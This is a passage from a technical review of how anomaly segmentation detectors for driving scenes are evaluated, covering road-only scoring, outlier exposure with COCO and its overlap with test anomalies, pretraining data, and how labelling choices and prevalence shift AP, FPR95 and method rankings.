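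Part of the whole-image difficulty comes from the labels. Lost and Found doesn't label background objects, so the whole-image evaluation treats them as normal, including the rubbish bin that the detector reasonably flagged. Fishyscapes Lost and Found avoids such errors by excluding background objects from scoring. *Detecting the Unexpected* (Lis, 2019) reports in its supplement that training the full resynthesis detector on Lost and Found's own anomaly labels raised its area from 0.82 to 0.94. That detector could learn both what the hazards look like and which objects the annotators ignored, so the gain does not show how much the labelling rule contributed.

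Removing the off-road pixels increases prevalence, and therefore AP. ROC area does not depend on prevalence, so its changes in the table reflect how hard the normal pixels are to separate from the anomalies. But a method can have a respectable ROC area and still produce many false alarms. When the SynBoost team reimplemented the resynthesis method and submitted it to Fishyscapes Lost and Found, its AP was only 5.7%.

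Chan and colleagues report AP and FPR95 for both whole-image and road-only scoring, though on different selections of Lost and Found images with different labels. The whole-image results below are from the Fishyscapes validation set, and the road-only results are from LostAndFound-NoKnown. The Mahalanobis method measures how far a pixel's features lie from those typical of the known classes. Maximized entropy trains the network to make uncertain predictions for objects from another dataset. All values are percentages.

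| Method | AP, whole image | AP, road only | FPR95, whole image | FPR95, road only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 0.3 | 0.8 | 95 | 95 |
| Softmax score | 5.6 | 30.1 | 40.5 | 33.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 32.9 | 55.0 | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Image resynthesis | 5.1 | 57.1 | 29.8 | 8.8 |
| Maximized entropy | 44.3 | 77.9 | 37.7 | 9.7 |

Image resynthesis has a slightly lower AP than the plain softmax score over the whole image but a much higher AP on the road. Its AP rises elevenfold from the first task to the second, while the chance level rises less than threefold, so prevalence alone is unlikely to explain the increase. The Mahalanobis method has the lowest FPR95 of all the methods tested over the whole image, but four others have a lower FPR95 on the road. A developer who used only one of these columns to pick a detector could easily make a poor choice for the other task.

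### Detectors with a built-in road restriction

A road-only score relies on annotators to draw the road. In a car, a network has to find the road first, and some recent detectors include this step. How much this step helps depends on the labels. Suppose an image contains a 2,000-pixel tyre on the road and a 3,000-pixel chair on the pavement. One detector flags both objects perfectly, and another flags only the tyre.

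| Label of the chair | Detector that flags both | Detector that flags only the tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 40% |
| Void | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Not anomaly | Precision 40%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |

If a chair off the road is labelled void, its pixels are not scored, so a method gains nothing by ignoring it. Restricting predictions to the road can then improve the score only by removing false alarms on known classes, such as trees and house fronts. On RoadObstacle21, the restriction cannot improve the score at all, because everything off the road is void.

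Zheng and colleagues built a detector called SOTA, which starts from RbA's anomaly scores. They make a mask of the pixels that the segmentation network labels *road*, clean it up and multiply it by the anomaly scores, which sets the scores elsewhere to zero. If the network labels a tyre on the road *car*, the tyre leaves a hole in the mask, and the multiplication removes the scores that the detector needs to find it.

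Zheng and colleagues say they fill such holes by shrinking the mask and then expanding it. In standard image processing, that order removes small specks and leaves holes open, while the reverse order fills them, so their description may have the steps reversed. The detector has some protection either way, because it also receives the unrestricted scores and merges its output with them at the end. This helps with objects that extend beyond the road, but it also means the restriction is not absolute.

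Their experiments with parts of the detector switched off show how much the road information adds. The versions below RbA use the Segment Anything Model, a general network for outlining objects, which Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. All values are percentages.

| Version | AP, Road Anomaly | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found | FPR95, Road Anomaly | FPR95, Fishyscapes Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
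| RbA alone | 85.4 | 70.8 | 6.9 | 6.3 |
| Unrestricted scores as input | 92.3 | 73.0 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Unrestricted scores and road mask | 91.3 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Unrestricted and road-restricted scores | 92.4 | 74.9 | 4.3 | 4.9 |

Nearly all of the AP gain on Road Anomaly comes before the detector gets any road information. Adding the road-restricted scores then raises AP by 0.1 points on Road Anomaly and 1.9 points on Fishyscapes Lost and Found. A larger gain on Fishyscapes Lost and Found is expected, because all its anomalies are road hazards, while those in Road Anomaly may be beside the road. But the difference is small enough that another training run might change it. On RoadObstacle21, the full detector has an AP of 98.26%, against 98.24% for RbA. Zheng and colleagues did not test on Fishyscapes Static, where a strict road restriction would probably do the most harm.

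In *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, Yan and Elger (2026) fill in the outline of the predicted road and look for gaps that the network did not recognise as road. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. If none fits well enough, the gap gets an anomaly score of 0.99. Pixels elsewhere keep their scores from Maskomaly, the method Yan and Elger build on.

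The table compares Maskomaly with their detector, run without the optional descriptions of unusual objects that they also tried. The results are for validation images, except for Road Anomaly, which has no validation split. All values are percentages.

| Test set | Position of the anomalies | AP, Maskomaly | AP, with road module | FPR95, Maskomaly | FPR95, with road module |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
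| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | On the road | 17.2 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 11.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static | Almost anywhere | 53.1 | 65.4 | 40.9 | 31.6 |
| RoadObstacle21 | On the road | 88.5 | 93.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Road Anomaly | On or near the road | 73.2 | 75.3 | 28.9 | 28.9 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Anywhere | 94.1 | 92.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The gain is by far the largest on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, where the anomalies are on the road but the rest of the scene is also evaluated. Raising the scores of real hazards to 0.99 puts them above most false alarms in the background. RoadObstacle21 doesn't count those false alarms, and Maskomaly already did well on it, so it had less room to improve. The small loss on RoadAnomaly21 means little because it was measured on ten images.

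Yan and Elger's formula raises scores only on the road and never lowers them elsewhere, even though they describe their module as suppressing false alarms near areas where a car cannot drive. The detector can therefore still find a bird in the sky if Maskomaly does, so it depends less on a road-only labelling rule than its name suggests.

The module does depend on where the labelled objects lie and whether known classes count as anomalies. An object surrounded by road leaves a hole that filling the outline recovers, but an object at the edge may leave only a notch in the outline, which the module could miss. The module therefore suits RoadObstacle21, whose obstacles are all enclosed by road. The CLIP check also discards gaps that look like known classes. This is correct for Fishyscapes Lost and Found but wrong under the original Lost and Found labels, which count a child or a bicycle in the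 lane as an obstacle.

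## When training outliers resemble test anomalies

Outlier exposure trains a detector with images or pasted objects from another dataset that stand in for anomalies. Maximized entropy, the method with the highest AP on both *SegmentMeIfYouCan* test sets in 2021, used photographs of objects outside the Cityscapes classes for this purpose. RbA, the starting point for Zheng and colleagues' detector, can also use outlier exposure. The technique often raises scores a great deal, but the stand-ins may be the same kinds of object as the anomalies in the test. A detector trained on cows may then do well because it recognises cows, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it detects kinds of object that were not in its training data.

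### Two ways to train on outliers

Maximized entropy starts with a finished Cityscapes network and trains it a little further. Chan and colleagues give the loss as a weighted sum of two terms:

L = (1 − λ) · L_in + λ · L_out

L_in is the usual segmentation loss on Cityscapes pixels. L_out is the average, over the outlier pixels, of

−(1/19) · [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₉]

and λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The outlier term is smallest when every class has a share of 1/19, so training pushes the network towards indecision on outliers. For one such pixel, the derivative with respect to the value z_c is p_c − 1/19. Suppose the network gives *car* a share of 0.7, *person* 0.2 and the other 17 classes equal parts of the remaining 0.1. The derivatives are then about 0.65 for *car*, 0.15 for *person* and −0.05 for each of the others. The next update lowers the first two values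 and raises the rest.

The anomaly score is the entropy of the shares, −Σ p_c log p_c. It is 1.09 for the pixel above and reaches its maximum of 2.94 when all shares are equal. Blum and colleagues had already trained a network towards equal shares on Cityscapes void pixels, with poor results on real hazards. Maximized entropy instead uses outliers from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with outlines for 80 classes of object. The extra training reduces ordinary accuracy only slightly. The overlap between predicted and true regions on Cityscapes is 89.3%, compared with 90.3% for the network used for the plain softmax score.

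Judging by their names, nine COCO classes correspond to Cityscapes classes: person, bicycle, car, motorcycle, bus, train, truck, traffic light and stop sign. Chan and colleagues use only COCO images that contain no object class also found in Cityscapes. This excludes an image of a cow next to a car but allows one of a cow in an empty field. The second image still contains *vegetation* and *sky*, which are Cityscapes classes but not among COCO's 80 object classes. This is harmless if the outlier term covers only the pixels inside the cow's outline.

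In *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021) object to training on whole COCO photographs. Nearly all the labels in such images are outliers, which they say makes training unstable, and the network loses the street context around the objects. To train their detector, PEBAL, they cut objects out of COCO images along their outlines and paste them into Cityscapes images, so that each image has both normal and outlier pixels.

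PEBAL also replaces entropy with an *energy* score:

E = −log [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₁₉)]

Energy reflects the overall level of a pixel's class values, which softmax discards. A pixel with a value of 2 for *person* and −3 for each of the other 18 classes has an energy of −2.1. Adding 8 to all 19 values leaves the softmax probability for *person* at 0.89 but lowers the energy to −10.1. Training penalises normal pixels with an energy above −12 and outlier pixels with an energy below −6, in both cases by the squared distance from the limit.

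A twentieth output lets the network abstain from choosing a known class. The loss gives it partial credit for abstaining, divided by a penalty equal to the square of the energy, E². The penalty is about 4.5 at an energy of −2.1 and 102 at −10.1, so the network gets substantial credit for abstaining only where no known class has a large value. At test time, PEBAL uses the smoothed energy as its anomaly score. Tian and colleagues train only the last block of the network, which has 1.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 137.1 million for maximized entropy.

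On Lost and Found, the change of loss apparently mattered more than the pasting. Entropy without training outliers had an AP of 50.7%, and maximizing entropy on whole COCO photographs reached 71.2%. When Tian and colleagues pasted COCO objects but kept an entropy-based loss, AP was 69.0%. With the full PEBAL method, which also changes the loss, it was 78.3%.

### Which test objects are in the outlier datasets

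Filtering out the Cityscapes classes keeps known objects from serving as outliers, but it can't remove the kinds of objects that appear as test anomalies, because they lie outside those classes too. The table compares objects from three test sets with COCO and ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes that developers usually use with a list of 150 classes.

| Test objects | In COCO's 80 classes? | In ADE20K's 150 classes? |
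|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static: bird, cat, cow, dog, horse, sheep | All six | All six, under *animal* |
| Fishyscapes Static: aeroplane, boat, bottle, chair, sofa, TV monitor | All six | All six |
| RoadAnomaly21: elephant, cow, horse | All three | All three, under *animal* |
| RoadAnomaly21: aeroplane, boat on a trailer | Aeroplane and boat | Aeroplane and boat |
| RoadAnomaly21: jet ski, rickshaw, carriage, tractor | None | None |
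| RoadAnomaly21: traffic cone, tent, piano | None | Tent |
| RoadObstacle21: stuffed toy, sleigh, tree stump | Some toys, under *teddy bear* | Toys, under *plaything* |

The overlap with COCO is complete for Fishyscapes Static and large for RoadAnomaly21, because two thirds of RoadAnomaly21's images contain an animal. An object can also appear in COCO's photographs without having a COCO label. For example, COCO has no label for carriages, but a picture of a horse may well include one.

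What the filter removes depends heavily on the class list. In BDD-Anomaly, the anomalies are motorcycles, trains and bicycles, which are all COCO classes. Filtering COCO against the Cityscapes classes removes all three. But a developer who trains on BDD-Anomaly's own images, and filters COCO against that dataset's shorter list of known classes, would leave them in the training outliers. The detector would then train on the same classes it has to detect as anomalies.

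Tian and colleagues state that their training outliers do not overlap in type with the test anomalies. They describe drawing 297 images from COCO after excluding those with objects from Cityscapes or from their validation and test sets. Excluding the nine Cityscapes classes and the twelve pasted ones would leave at most 59 COCO classes, yet they describe an experiment in the same paper as using all 80. In *RbA*, Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022) say instead that PEBAL draws 300 new images in every training round from about 40,000 that lack Cityscapes objects. They mention no exclusion of test classes. These descriptions cannot all be exact, so PEBAL may have trained on images of cows.

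### What the benchmark rules allow

Blum and colleagues declined to train on Pascal VOC, the source of their pasted objects, because a developer should not know where the unknown objects come from. They also criticise an earlier experiment for assuming that a large outlier dataset is available, which they call unrealistic in an open world. The same reasoning counts against training on COCO, which has different photographs but includes all twelve classes of pasted object.

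Blum and colleagues also planned a partial safeguard, a third dataset called Fishyscapes Web. Every three months, a script searches the web for recently uploaded pictures of objects and pastes them into Cityscapes images. They then run the previously submitted programs on the new version. Developers can't have trained on those particular pictures, but the script works from a list of keywords, and a new picture of a cow doesn't test how a detector handles unfamiliar kinds of object if it has already trained on cows.

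The *SegmentMeIfYouCan* rules are more permissive. They allow outlier data both for training the detector and for reducing the effects of unfamiliar scenery, and they require only that the data differ from the known classes, not from the test anomalies. Elephants from COCO are therefore acceptable. A cautious participant could still leave them out, because the test images are public and visibly contain elephants, even though the labels are secret.

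In the results tables, a tick or a cross shows whether a method uses outlier data, but a tick doesn't identify the dataset or its classes. The void classifier, SynBoost and maximized entropy all have a tick, although the first two learned from void pixels in Cityscapes and the third from COCO. A cross means the method itself uses no outlier data, but the underlying network may still have learned from other photographs.

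### Scores for animals, vehicles and other objects

If overlap inflates scores, a detector trained with COCO should do best on the kinds of anomaly that COCO contains. Chan and colleagues report their RoadAnomaly21 results separately for images with only animals (59), only vehicles (23) and only other objects (11). All values are percentages.

| Method | Outlier data | AP, animals | AP, vehicles | AP, other | FPR95, animals | FPR95, vehicles | FPR95, other |
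|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | None | 25.2 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 75.6 | 71.9 | 57.7 |
| Embedding density | None | 43.9 | 30.3 | 24.2 | 63.2 | 88.4 | 58.4 |
| Image resynthesis | None | 51.4 | 57.8 | 40.4 | 26.5 | 25.6 | 55.1 |
| SynBoost | Void | 54.7 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 66.2 | 61.7 | 62.6 |
| Maximized entropy | COCO | 92.2 | 79.0 | 51.6 | 7.2 | 17.8 | 18.3 |

The softmax score and maximized entropy use the same type of network, but maximized entropy's AP is higher by 67 points on animals, 49 on vehicles and 26 on other objects. COCO covers many of the animals, a few of the vehicles and hardly any of the other objects, so the gains follow the order we would expect if overlap with COCO increased them.

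Embedding density's results weaken this inference. The method used no outlier data, yet its AP is 13.6 points higher on animals than on vehicles, about the same gap as maximized entropy's 13.2. Animals may look less like anything in Cityscapes than carriages and rickshaws do. Maximized entropy is also the only one of the ten methods compared here that trained on COCO, so the inference can't be checked against a second method.

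Prevalence could explain part of the low AP on other objects, because AP tends to fall when anomalies cover less of the scored area. Chan and colleagues don't publish prevalence by category, but the results of their weakest method, a group of separately trained networks, allow a rough estimate. Its AP on the whole test set was 17.7%, barely above the 14.4% or so that random scores would get. It scored 16.7% on animals, 18.8% on vehicles and only 10.4% on other objects, so prevalence in the last group is probably below 10%. FPR95 does not depend on prevalence, and by that measure maximized entropy does about equally well on vehicles and other objects, at 17.8% and 18.3%. It still does better on animals, at 7.2%. The large AP difference between vehicles and other objects is therefore weak evidence about overlap.

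Object size is harder to rule out as an explanation. All the methods had trouble with small anomalies, and Chan and colleagues give no sizes by category. Elephants photographed up close would be easier to detect than distant cones, whatever the detector trained on. But the plain softmax score did no better on animals, so size would have to help the stronger method more. The last group also has only 11 images, so one large tent could change the pooled result considerably.

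Chan and colleagues attribute the differences between categories to the difficulty of vehicles, writing that methods designed for anomaly segmentation do worse on vehicles than on the other categories. This fits their region-based F1 score, which balances missed and false regions. Maximized entropy scores 41.9% on animals, 16.2% on vehicles and 25.4% on other objects. The claim doesn't fit AP, where vehicles come second for maximized entropy and first for SynBoost and image resynthesis. Chan and colleagues do not discuss overlap with COCO. On this evidence, overlap is a reasonable explanation for some of the animal result, but similarity to known classes explains much of the same pattern.

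### Pasted objects and real hazards

Fishyscapes allows another comparison, because COCO contains every class pasted into Static but only some of the hazards in Lost and Found, where crates and loose cargo are typical. The table gives FPR95 on the hidden test sets, as reported by Tian and colleagues from the public leaderboard. The SML method adjusts each pixel's largest class value for the usual level of that class.

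| Method | Outlier data | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | None | 39.8 | 44.9 |
| SML | None | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| Embedding density, minimum over layers | None | 17.4 | 47.2 |
| SynBoost | Void | 18.8 | 15.8 |
| Discriminative Outlier Detection Head | ImageNet | 0.3 | 19.0 |
| PEBAL | COCO | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The two detectors trained on general photo collections are nearly perfect on Static and clearly worse on real hazards. Shared classes between the training outliers and Static's anomalies could cause this, but so could a shared pasting technique. PEBAL trains on objects pasted into Cityscapes images, like those in Static, so it might learn to detect traces of editing.

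Maximized entropy helps separate the two explanations because it trains on whole photographs, with no pasting. On the Fishyscapes validation images, its FPR95 on Static was 13.6%, compared with 23.3% for plain entropy without outliers. On Lost and Found, the FPR95 fell only from 40.3% to 37.7%. Training on COCO helped more on Static, where the classes overlap, even without pasting. But the overlap may not be the cause, because the test sets also differ in other ways, including the size of the objects and the streets behind them. Embedding density, which trained on no outliers, also does far better on Static.

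### Experiments that vary the outliers

Tian and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained PEBAL on randomly chosen fractions of the COCO classes, with six random seeds for each fraction. The first and last rows below come from their main validation results, and the other rows appear to use the same set-up. The first row uses the energy score with no outlier training. Values after ± are standard deviations.

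| COCO classes used | AP, Static | AP, Lost and Found | FPR95, Static | FPR95, Lost and Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 41.8 |
| 1% (one class) | 85.8 ± 1.0 | 53.6 ± 3.7 | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 91.4 ± 1.3 | 55.1 ± 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 |
| 50% | 91.9 ± 0.7 | 56.7 ± 2.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| 75% | 91.9 ± 0.6 | 57.9 ± 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Main result | 92.1 | 58.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

A single outlier class gives about 88% of the total AP gain on both test sets. If Tian and colleagues drew from all 80 classes, the chance of picking one of the twelve in Static was 15%, so about one of the six single-class runs would have trained on a test class. They give dining tables, laptops and clocks as examples of irrelevant outliers. Training on one class of objects like these apparently taught the network to flag quite different objects.

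In the rows further down, a random 10% of the classes includes on average about one of Static's twelve, and a random 75% includes nine. If a detector mainly learned to recognise the particular classes it trained on, AP on Static should have risen steeply between those rows, but it rose by only half a point. AP has less room to improve near 92%, and the validation set has only 30 images, but this is still the best evidence against a large effect of class overlap. If Tian and colleagues did exclude the test classes, as they say, the experiment cannot measure overlap, but it is even stronger evidence of transfer.

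Pasting may still explain part of the Static result, but it cannot easily explain the gain on Lost and Found, which consists of real photographs. AP there rose from 16.1% to 53.6% with one outlier class, although the comparison also includes the effects of PEBAL's loss and smoothing.

Tian and colleagues also varied the number of outlier images. With 5% of them, AP was still 89.1% on Static and 54.3% on Lost and Found. If that means 5% of 297, the detector needed only about 15 outlier images. They say this test covered all 80 COCO classes at every setting, which is hard to reconcile with so few images.

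Nayal and colleagues tested RbA with and without pasted COCO objects. RbA flags regions that do not match any known class. For the version with pasted objects, they used the same 300 COCO images throughout, pasted objects from them with a probability of 10%, and adjusted only 0.21% of the network. They repeated the comparison with five backbones, the parts of the network that extract features from the image. In the table, "gap closed" is the gain in AP divided by the difference between the first AP value and 100%.

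| Backbone | AP, Road Anomaly, without → with COCO | Gap closed | AP, Fishyscapes Lost and Found, without → with COCO | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 38.1 → 61.9 | 38% | 30.1 → 47.1 | 24% |
| WideResNet38 | 21.6 → 52.0 | 39% | 24.8 → 44.6 | 26% |
| MViT | 57.2 → 73.1 | 37% | 47.8 → 63.7 | 30% |
| MixT | 65.7 → 78.1 | 36% | 40.3 → 51.3 | 18% |
| Swin-B | 78.5 → 85.4 | 32% | 61.0 → 70.8 | 25% |

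With every backbone, training with COCO outliers closes more of the gap on Road Anomaly, the set with many animals. This is consistent with overlap between the training outliers and the test anomalies, though Road Anomaly also has larger objects. The choice of backbone matters more than the outliers do, since Swin-B without COCO has a slightly higher AP on Road Anomaly than any of the other four backbones with it.

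On the hidden RoadAnomaly21 test set, RbA reached an AP of 86.1% when trained without outliers and 90.9% when trained with them. Even without outliers, it scored higher than maximized entropy (85.5%) and PEBAL (49.1%), which both trained on COCO outliers. A detector can therefore do well on this animal-heavy set without COCO outliers, and training on them doesn't guarantee a high score.

NFlowJS, another method in the same comparison, trains on artificial outliers from a generative network. It matches maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21, at 85.6% against 85.1%, but reaches only 56.9% on RoadAnomaly21. The real photographs of animals in maximized entropy's training data could explain the gap on RoadAnomaly21, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for this to be a controlled test. Nayal and colleagues argue more broadly that synthetic outliers often generalise poorly to real anomalies.

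### Exposure through pretraining

Even without COCO, RbA learns from more than Cityscapes, because developers usually start with a backbone trained on ImageNet. Even the standard 1,000-class version of ImageNet has about 400 animal classes. The table shows what different kinds of training can contribute when the test object is an elephant.

| Training data | Elephants in the images? | Information about them | Told to flag them? |
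|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Very unlikely | None | No |
| ImageNet | Yes | Name of the species | No |
| Mapillary Vistas | Possible | At most the label *ground animal* | No |
| Outliers from COCO | Yes | Outline, marked as outlier | Yes |
| Segment Anything's training images | Almost certainly | Outlines without names | No |
| CLIP's images and captions | Almost certainly | Text that may name them | No |

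Mapillary Vistas is a collection of street scenes from around the world that developers use to prepare networks for Cityscapes. Its labels include *bird* and *ground animal*, so a network trained on the full list learns to classify animals. Switching to the 19 Cityscapes classes removes that output, but the network may keep the features behind it. Nayal and colleagues criticise DenseHybrid, a detector that does well on both *SegmentMeIfYouCan* sets, because its developers fine-tuned a different model for each benchmark on several datasets, including ADE20K and Vistas.

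The benefit of such pretraining is uncertain. The WideResNet38 network that Chan and colleagues used came from Nvidia, which often pretrained its street-scene networks on Vistas. Tian and colleagues tested the plain softmax score on Road Anomaly and got an AP of 15.7% with this network and 20.6% with a smaller ResNet101. If the Nvidia network had learned about animals from Vistas, that did not visibly improve the softmax score. A method that uses internal features might benefit more.

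The detectors of 2025 and 2026 combine several kinds of exposure. Zheng and colleagues report results for the COCO-trained version of RbA, and they also train their own additions on images with outliers. These additions use the Segment Anything Model, which learned object boundaries from a very large collection of general photographs, and this also helps with unfamiliar objects. UNO and Mask2Anomaly were trained on outlier images too.

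Yan and Elger's 2026 road module depends on CLIP, which was trained on pictures and text from the web. CLIP only has to rule out the 19 known classes, so nobody has to list elephants as anomalies. But its training data probably included both pictures of elephants and the word "elephant", which makes it easier to recognise that an elephant is not a car. The module's optional descriptions of unusual objects add more prior knowledge, because whoever writes them decides in advance what an anomaly might be.

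For all these detectors, "unknown" means outside the class list. An elephant is still outside that list, but it is no longer strictly unseen. A paper that claims such a detector finds "previously unseen" objects needs to specify whether those objects were absent from the segmentation, outlier or pretraining data.

### How to test whether exposure transfers

Outlier exposure is defensible because somebody building a car should use every available picture of animals on roads. It would make no sense to withhold them just to keep the detector from learning about animals. A high score on elephants then shows that the detector can find elephants, and it is misleading only if readers take it as a forecast for objects that nobody thought to collect. Exposure is legitimate even for making that forecast if detection transfers to classes missing from the outliers, and Tian and colleagues' results with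 a single class suggest that much of it does.

A stronger test would remove the overlap. One version of a detector would be trained on COCO without its ten animal classes, and another on COCO without ten classes of furniture, food or household goods. Both would use the same network and the same number of outlier pixels. If overlap matters, the version trained without animals should lose AP on animal images but not on images of vehicles or cones. Comparing the two versions' drops in AP would also control for object size and prevalence, since both are tested on the same images.

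Six training runs for each version might be enough to detect a large effect. If AP varies by about 3 points between runs, as it did on Lost and Found, the difference between two averages of six runs has a standard error of about 1.7 points. An effect of 5 points would be distinguishable from this variation, but one of 2 points would not.

Such a test would not change the backbone's pretraining. Researchers could remove the animal classes from ImageNet and retrain the backbone, which would take some compute. With web-scale collections, they would also have to find animals that no caption mentions, and they would probably miss some. Changing the test objects may be easier, for instance by building objects of no familiar kind and photographing them on a road.

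## How labelling choices change the scores

Scoring a fixed detector against different ground truths would measure the effect of labelling. An experiment on outlier exposure does not measure this, because it keeps the test labels fixed and varies the training data. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how large the labelling effect can be.

### One detector under three ground truths

A hypothetical test set has 1,000,000 pixels. The annotators agree that 10,000 show anomalies and 900,000 show known classes. They disagree about the other 90,000, which might show caravans, rickshaws or terrace furniture. At a fixed threshold, a detector flags 9,500 of the anomaly pixels, 9,000 of the known-class pixels and 45,000 of the disputed pixels.

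| Disputed pixels count as | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 9,500 / 18,500 = 51.4% | 95.0% | 9,000 / 900,000 = 1.0% |
| Normal | 9,500 / 63,500 = 15.0% | 95.0% | 54,000 / 990,000 = 5.5% |
| Anomaly | 54,500 / 63,500 = 85.8% | 54.5% | 9,000 / 900,000 = 1.0% |

In the first two rows recall is exactly 95%, so the false positive rate is also the FPR95. Relabelling void pixels as normal cannot raise precision, because it only adds false alarms. It can raise or lower FPR95, because the new rate is a weighted average of the rates on normal and disputed pixels, here 10/11 of 1% plus 1/11 of 50%. FPR95 rises here because the detector flags disputed pixels more often than normal ones. If it flagged fewer than 1% of the disputed pixels, relabelling them would lower FPR95.

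In the third row, the 45,000 flags on disputed pixels become correct detections, which lifts precision to 85.8%. But the detector now misses 45,500 anomaly pixels, and recall drops to 54.5%. The 1.0% in that row is therefore not an FPR95. To reach 95% recall, the detector needs a threshold low enough to flag another 40,500 of the missed pixels, which also produces more false alarms.

How many more depends on the full distribution of the anomaly scores. Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, with the same spread for every group and means set so that the detector flags exactly the numbers given above. AP and FPR95 are then roughly as follows.

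| Disputed pixels count as | Prevalence | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 1.1% | 92% | 1.0% |
| Normal | 1.0% | 53% | 5.5% |
| Anomaly | 10.0% | 79% | 23% |

Which relabelling worsens the score more depends on the metric. AP is lowest when the disputed pixels count as normal, because many of them score as high as real anomalies and become high-ranking false positives. FPR95 is worst when they count as anomalies, because the detector then has to find nearly all of them.

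Relabelling can also change which of two detectors scores higher. Suppose a second detector flags the same 9,500 anomaly pixels, 18,000 normal pixels and only 4,500 disputed ones.

| Disputed pixels count as | Precision, first detector | Precision, second detector | FPR95, first detector | FPR95, second detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Void | 51.4% | 34.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Normal | 15.0% | 29.7% | 5.5% | 2.3% |

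The first detector is better on both measures when the disputed pixels are void, but worse on both when they are labelled normal. If the pixels show caravans, choosing between these labels means deciding whether a caravan should set off an alarm, and the benchmark's designers make that decision before anyone submits a detector.

### Prevalence and precision

Labelling choices also change prevalence, and precision depends heavily on prevalence. With N scored pixels, prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F, a detector flags RπN anomaly pixels and F(1 − π)N normal ones. Precision, as before, is the first count divided by the sum of both. Dividing the first count by the second instead gives the odds, meaning correct flags per false alarm:

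precision / (1 − precision) = [π / (1 − π)] · (R / F)

A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate has an R/F of 95. From the pixel shares that Chan and colleagues publish, anomaly prevalence is 14.4% in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.28% in the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set. The odds that a flagged pixel is anomalous are therefore about 16 to 1 on the first and 0.27 to 1 on the second, which gives a precision of 94% and 21%. To reach 94% on the Fishyscapes set at the same recall, the detector would need a false positive rate 59 times lower, or about 0.017%. In an image of Cityscapes size, this would reduce false alarms from roughly 17,000 pixels to fewer than 300.

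AP averages precision over all levels of recall, so it also changes with prevalence. With the same bell curves for anomalies and normal pixels as before, the detector's AP would be about 99% at RoadAnomaly21's prevalence and 85% at the Fishyscapes set's. Its FPR95 would be 1.0% on both. Comparing the two AP values directly would suggest that the detector performs worse on the Fishyscapes images, although it separates anomalies from normal pixels equally well in both sets.

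The AP value alone is not enough to correct for prevalence, because AP condenses a whole curve into one number. Benchmark organisers have the recall and false positive rate at every threshold, so they could recalculate AP at any agreed prevalence and publish it next to the usual value.

Low prevalence also makes a test set more sensitive to disputed labels. The next table shows the effect of relabelling all void pixels as normal. The detector again has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, and it flags half of the void pixels.

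| Test set | Void share | Precision, void left out | Precision, void as normal | FPR95, void left out | FPR95, void as normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 4.0% | 94% | 82% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 18.6% | 21% | 2% | 1.0% | 10.2% |

The Fishyscapes set has more void pixels, but this only partly explains why precision drops so much. If void pixels made up only 4% of its images, precision would still fall from 21% to about 7%. These figures assume that the detector flags half of the void pixels, which is probably too many for things like the bonnet of the recording car, so the actual drop is probably smaller.

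### Reversals in published results

Some methods swap ranks between real test sets. In 2021, SynBoost scored 64.9% AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation set, ahead of maximized entropy at 44.3%. On RoadAnomaly21, SynBoost scored 56.4%, behind maximized entropy at 85.5%. Chan and colleagues ran ten methods on both sets, and 17 of the 45 pairs of methods changed order by AP.

Prevalence cannot explain the SynBoost reversal. A change in prevalence can change an AP ranking only if each detector has the lower false positive rate at some levels of recall. The ranking by FPR95, which prevalence does not affect, also reverses. SynBoost does better than the other detector on the Fishyscapes set (30.9% against 37.7%) but much worse on RoadAnomaly21 (61.9% against 15.0%). SynBoost's own AP is also higher on the Fishyscapes set than on RoadAnomaly21, even though anomalies are about fifty times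 rarer in the Fishyscapes set, which by itself would lower AP.

The table lists this reversal and five others. The figures in the PEBAL rows come from Nayal and colleagues, and the rest from Chan and colleagues. Road inpainting is a detector that fills in patches of road from their surroundings and compares the result with the photograph.

| Methods | First method ahead on | AP | Second method ahead on | AP | Same labelling policy? |
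|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynBoost, maximized entropy | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 64.9 to 44.3 | RoadAnomaly21 | 56.4 to 85.5 | No |
| Mahalanobis, image resynthesis | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 32.9 to 5.1 | RoadAnomaly21 | 20.0 to 52.3 | No |
| PEBAL, SynBoost | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 64.4 to 60.6 | RoadObstacle21 | 5.0 to 71.3 | No |
| PEBAL, SynBoost | Road Anomaly | 44.4 to 38.2 | RoadAnomaly21 | 49.1 to 56.4 | No |
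| Image resynthesis, SynBoost | RoadAnomaly21, validation | 76.4 to 68.8 | RoadAnomaly21, test | 52.3 to 56.4 | Yes |
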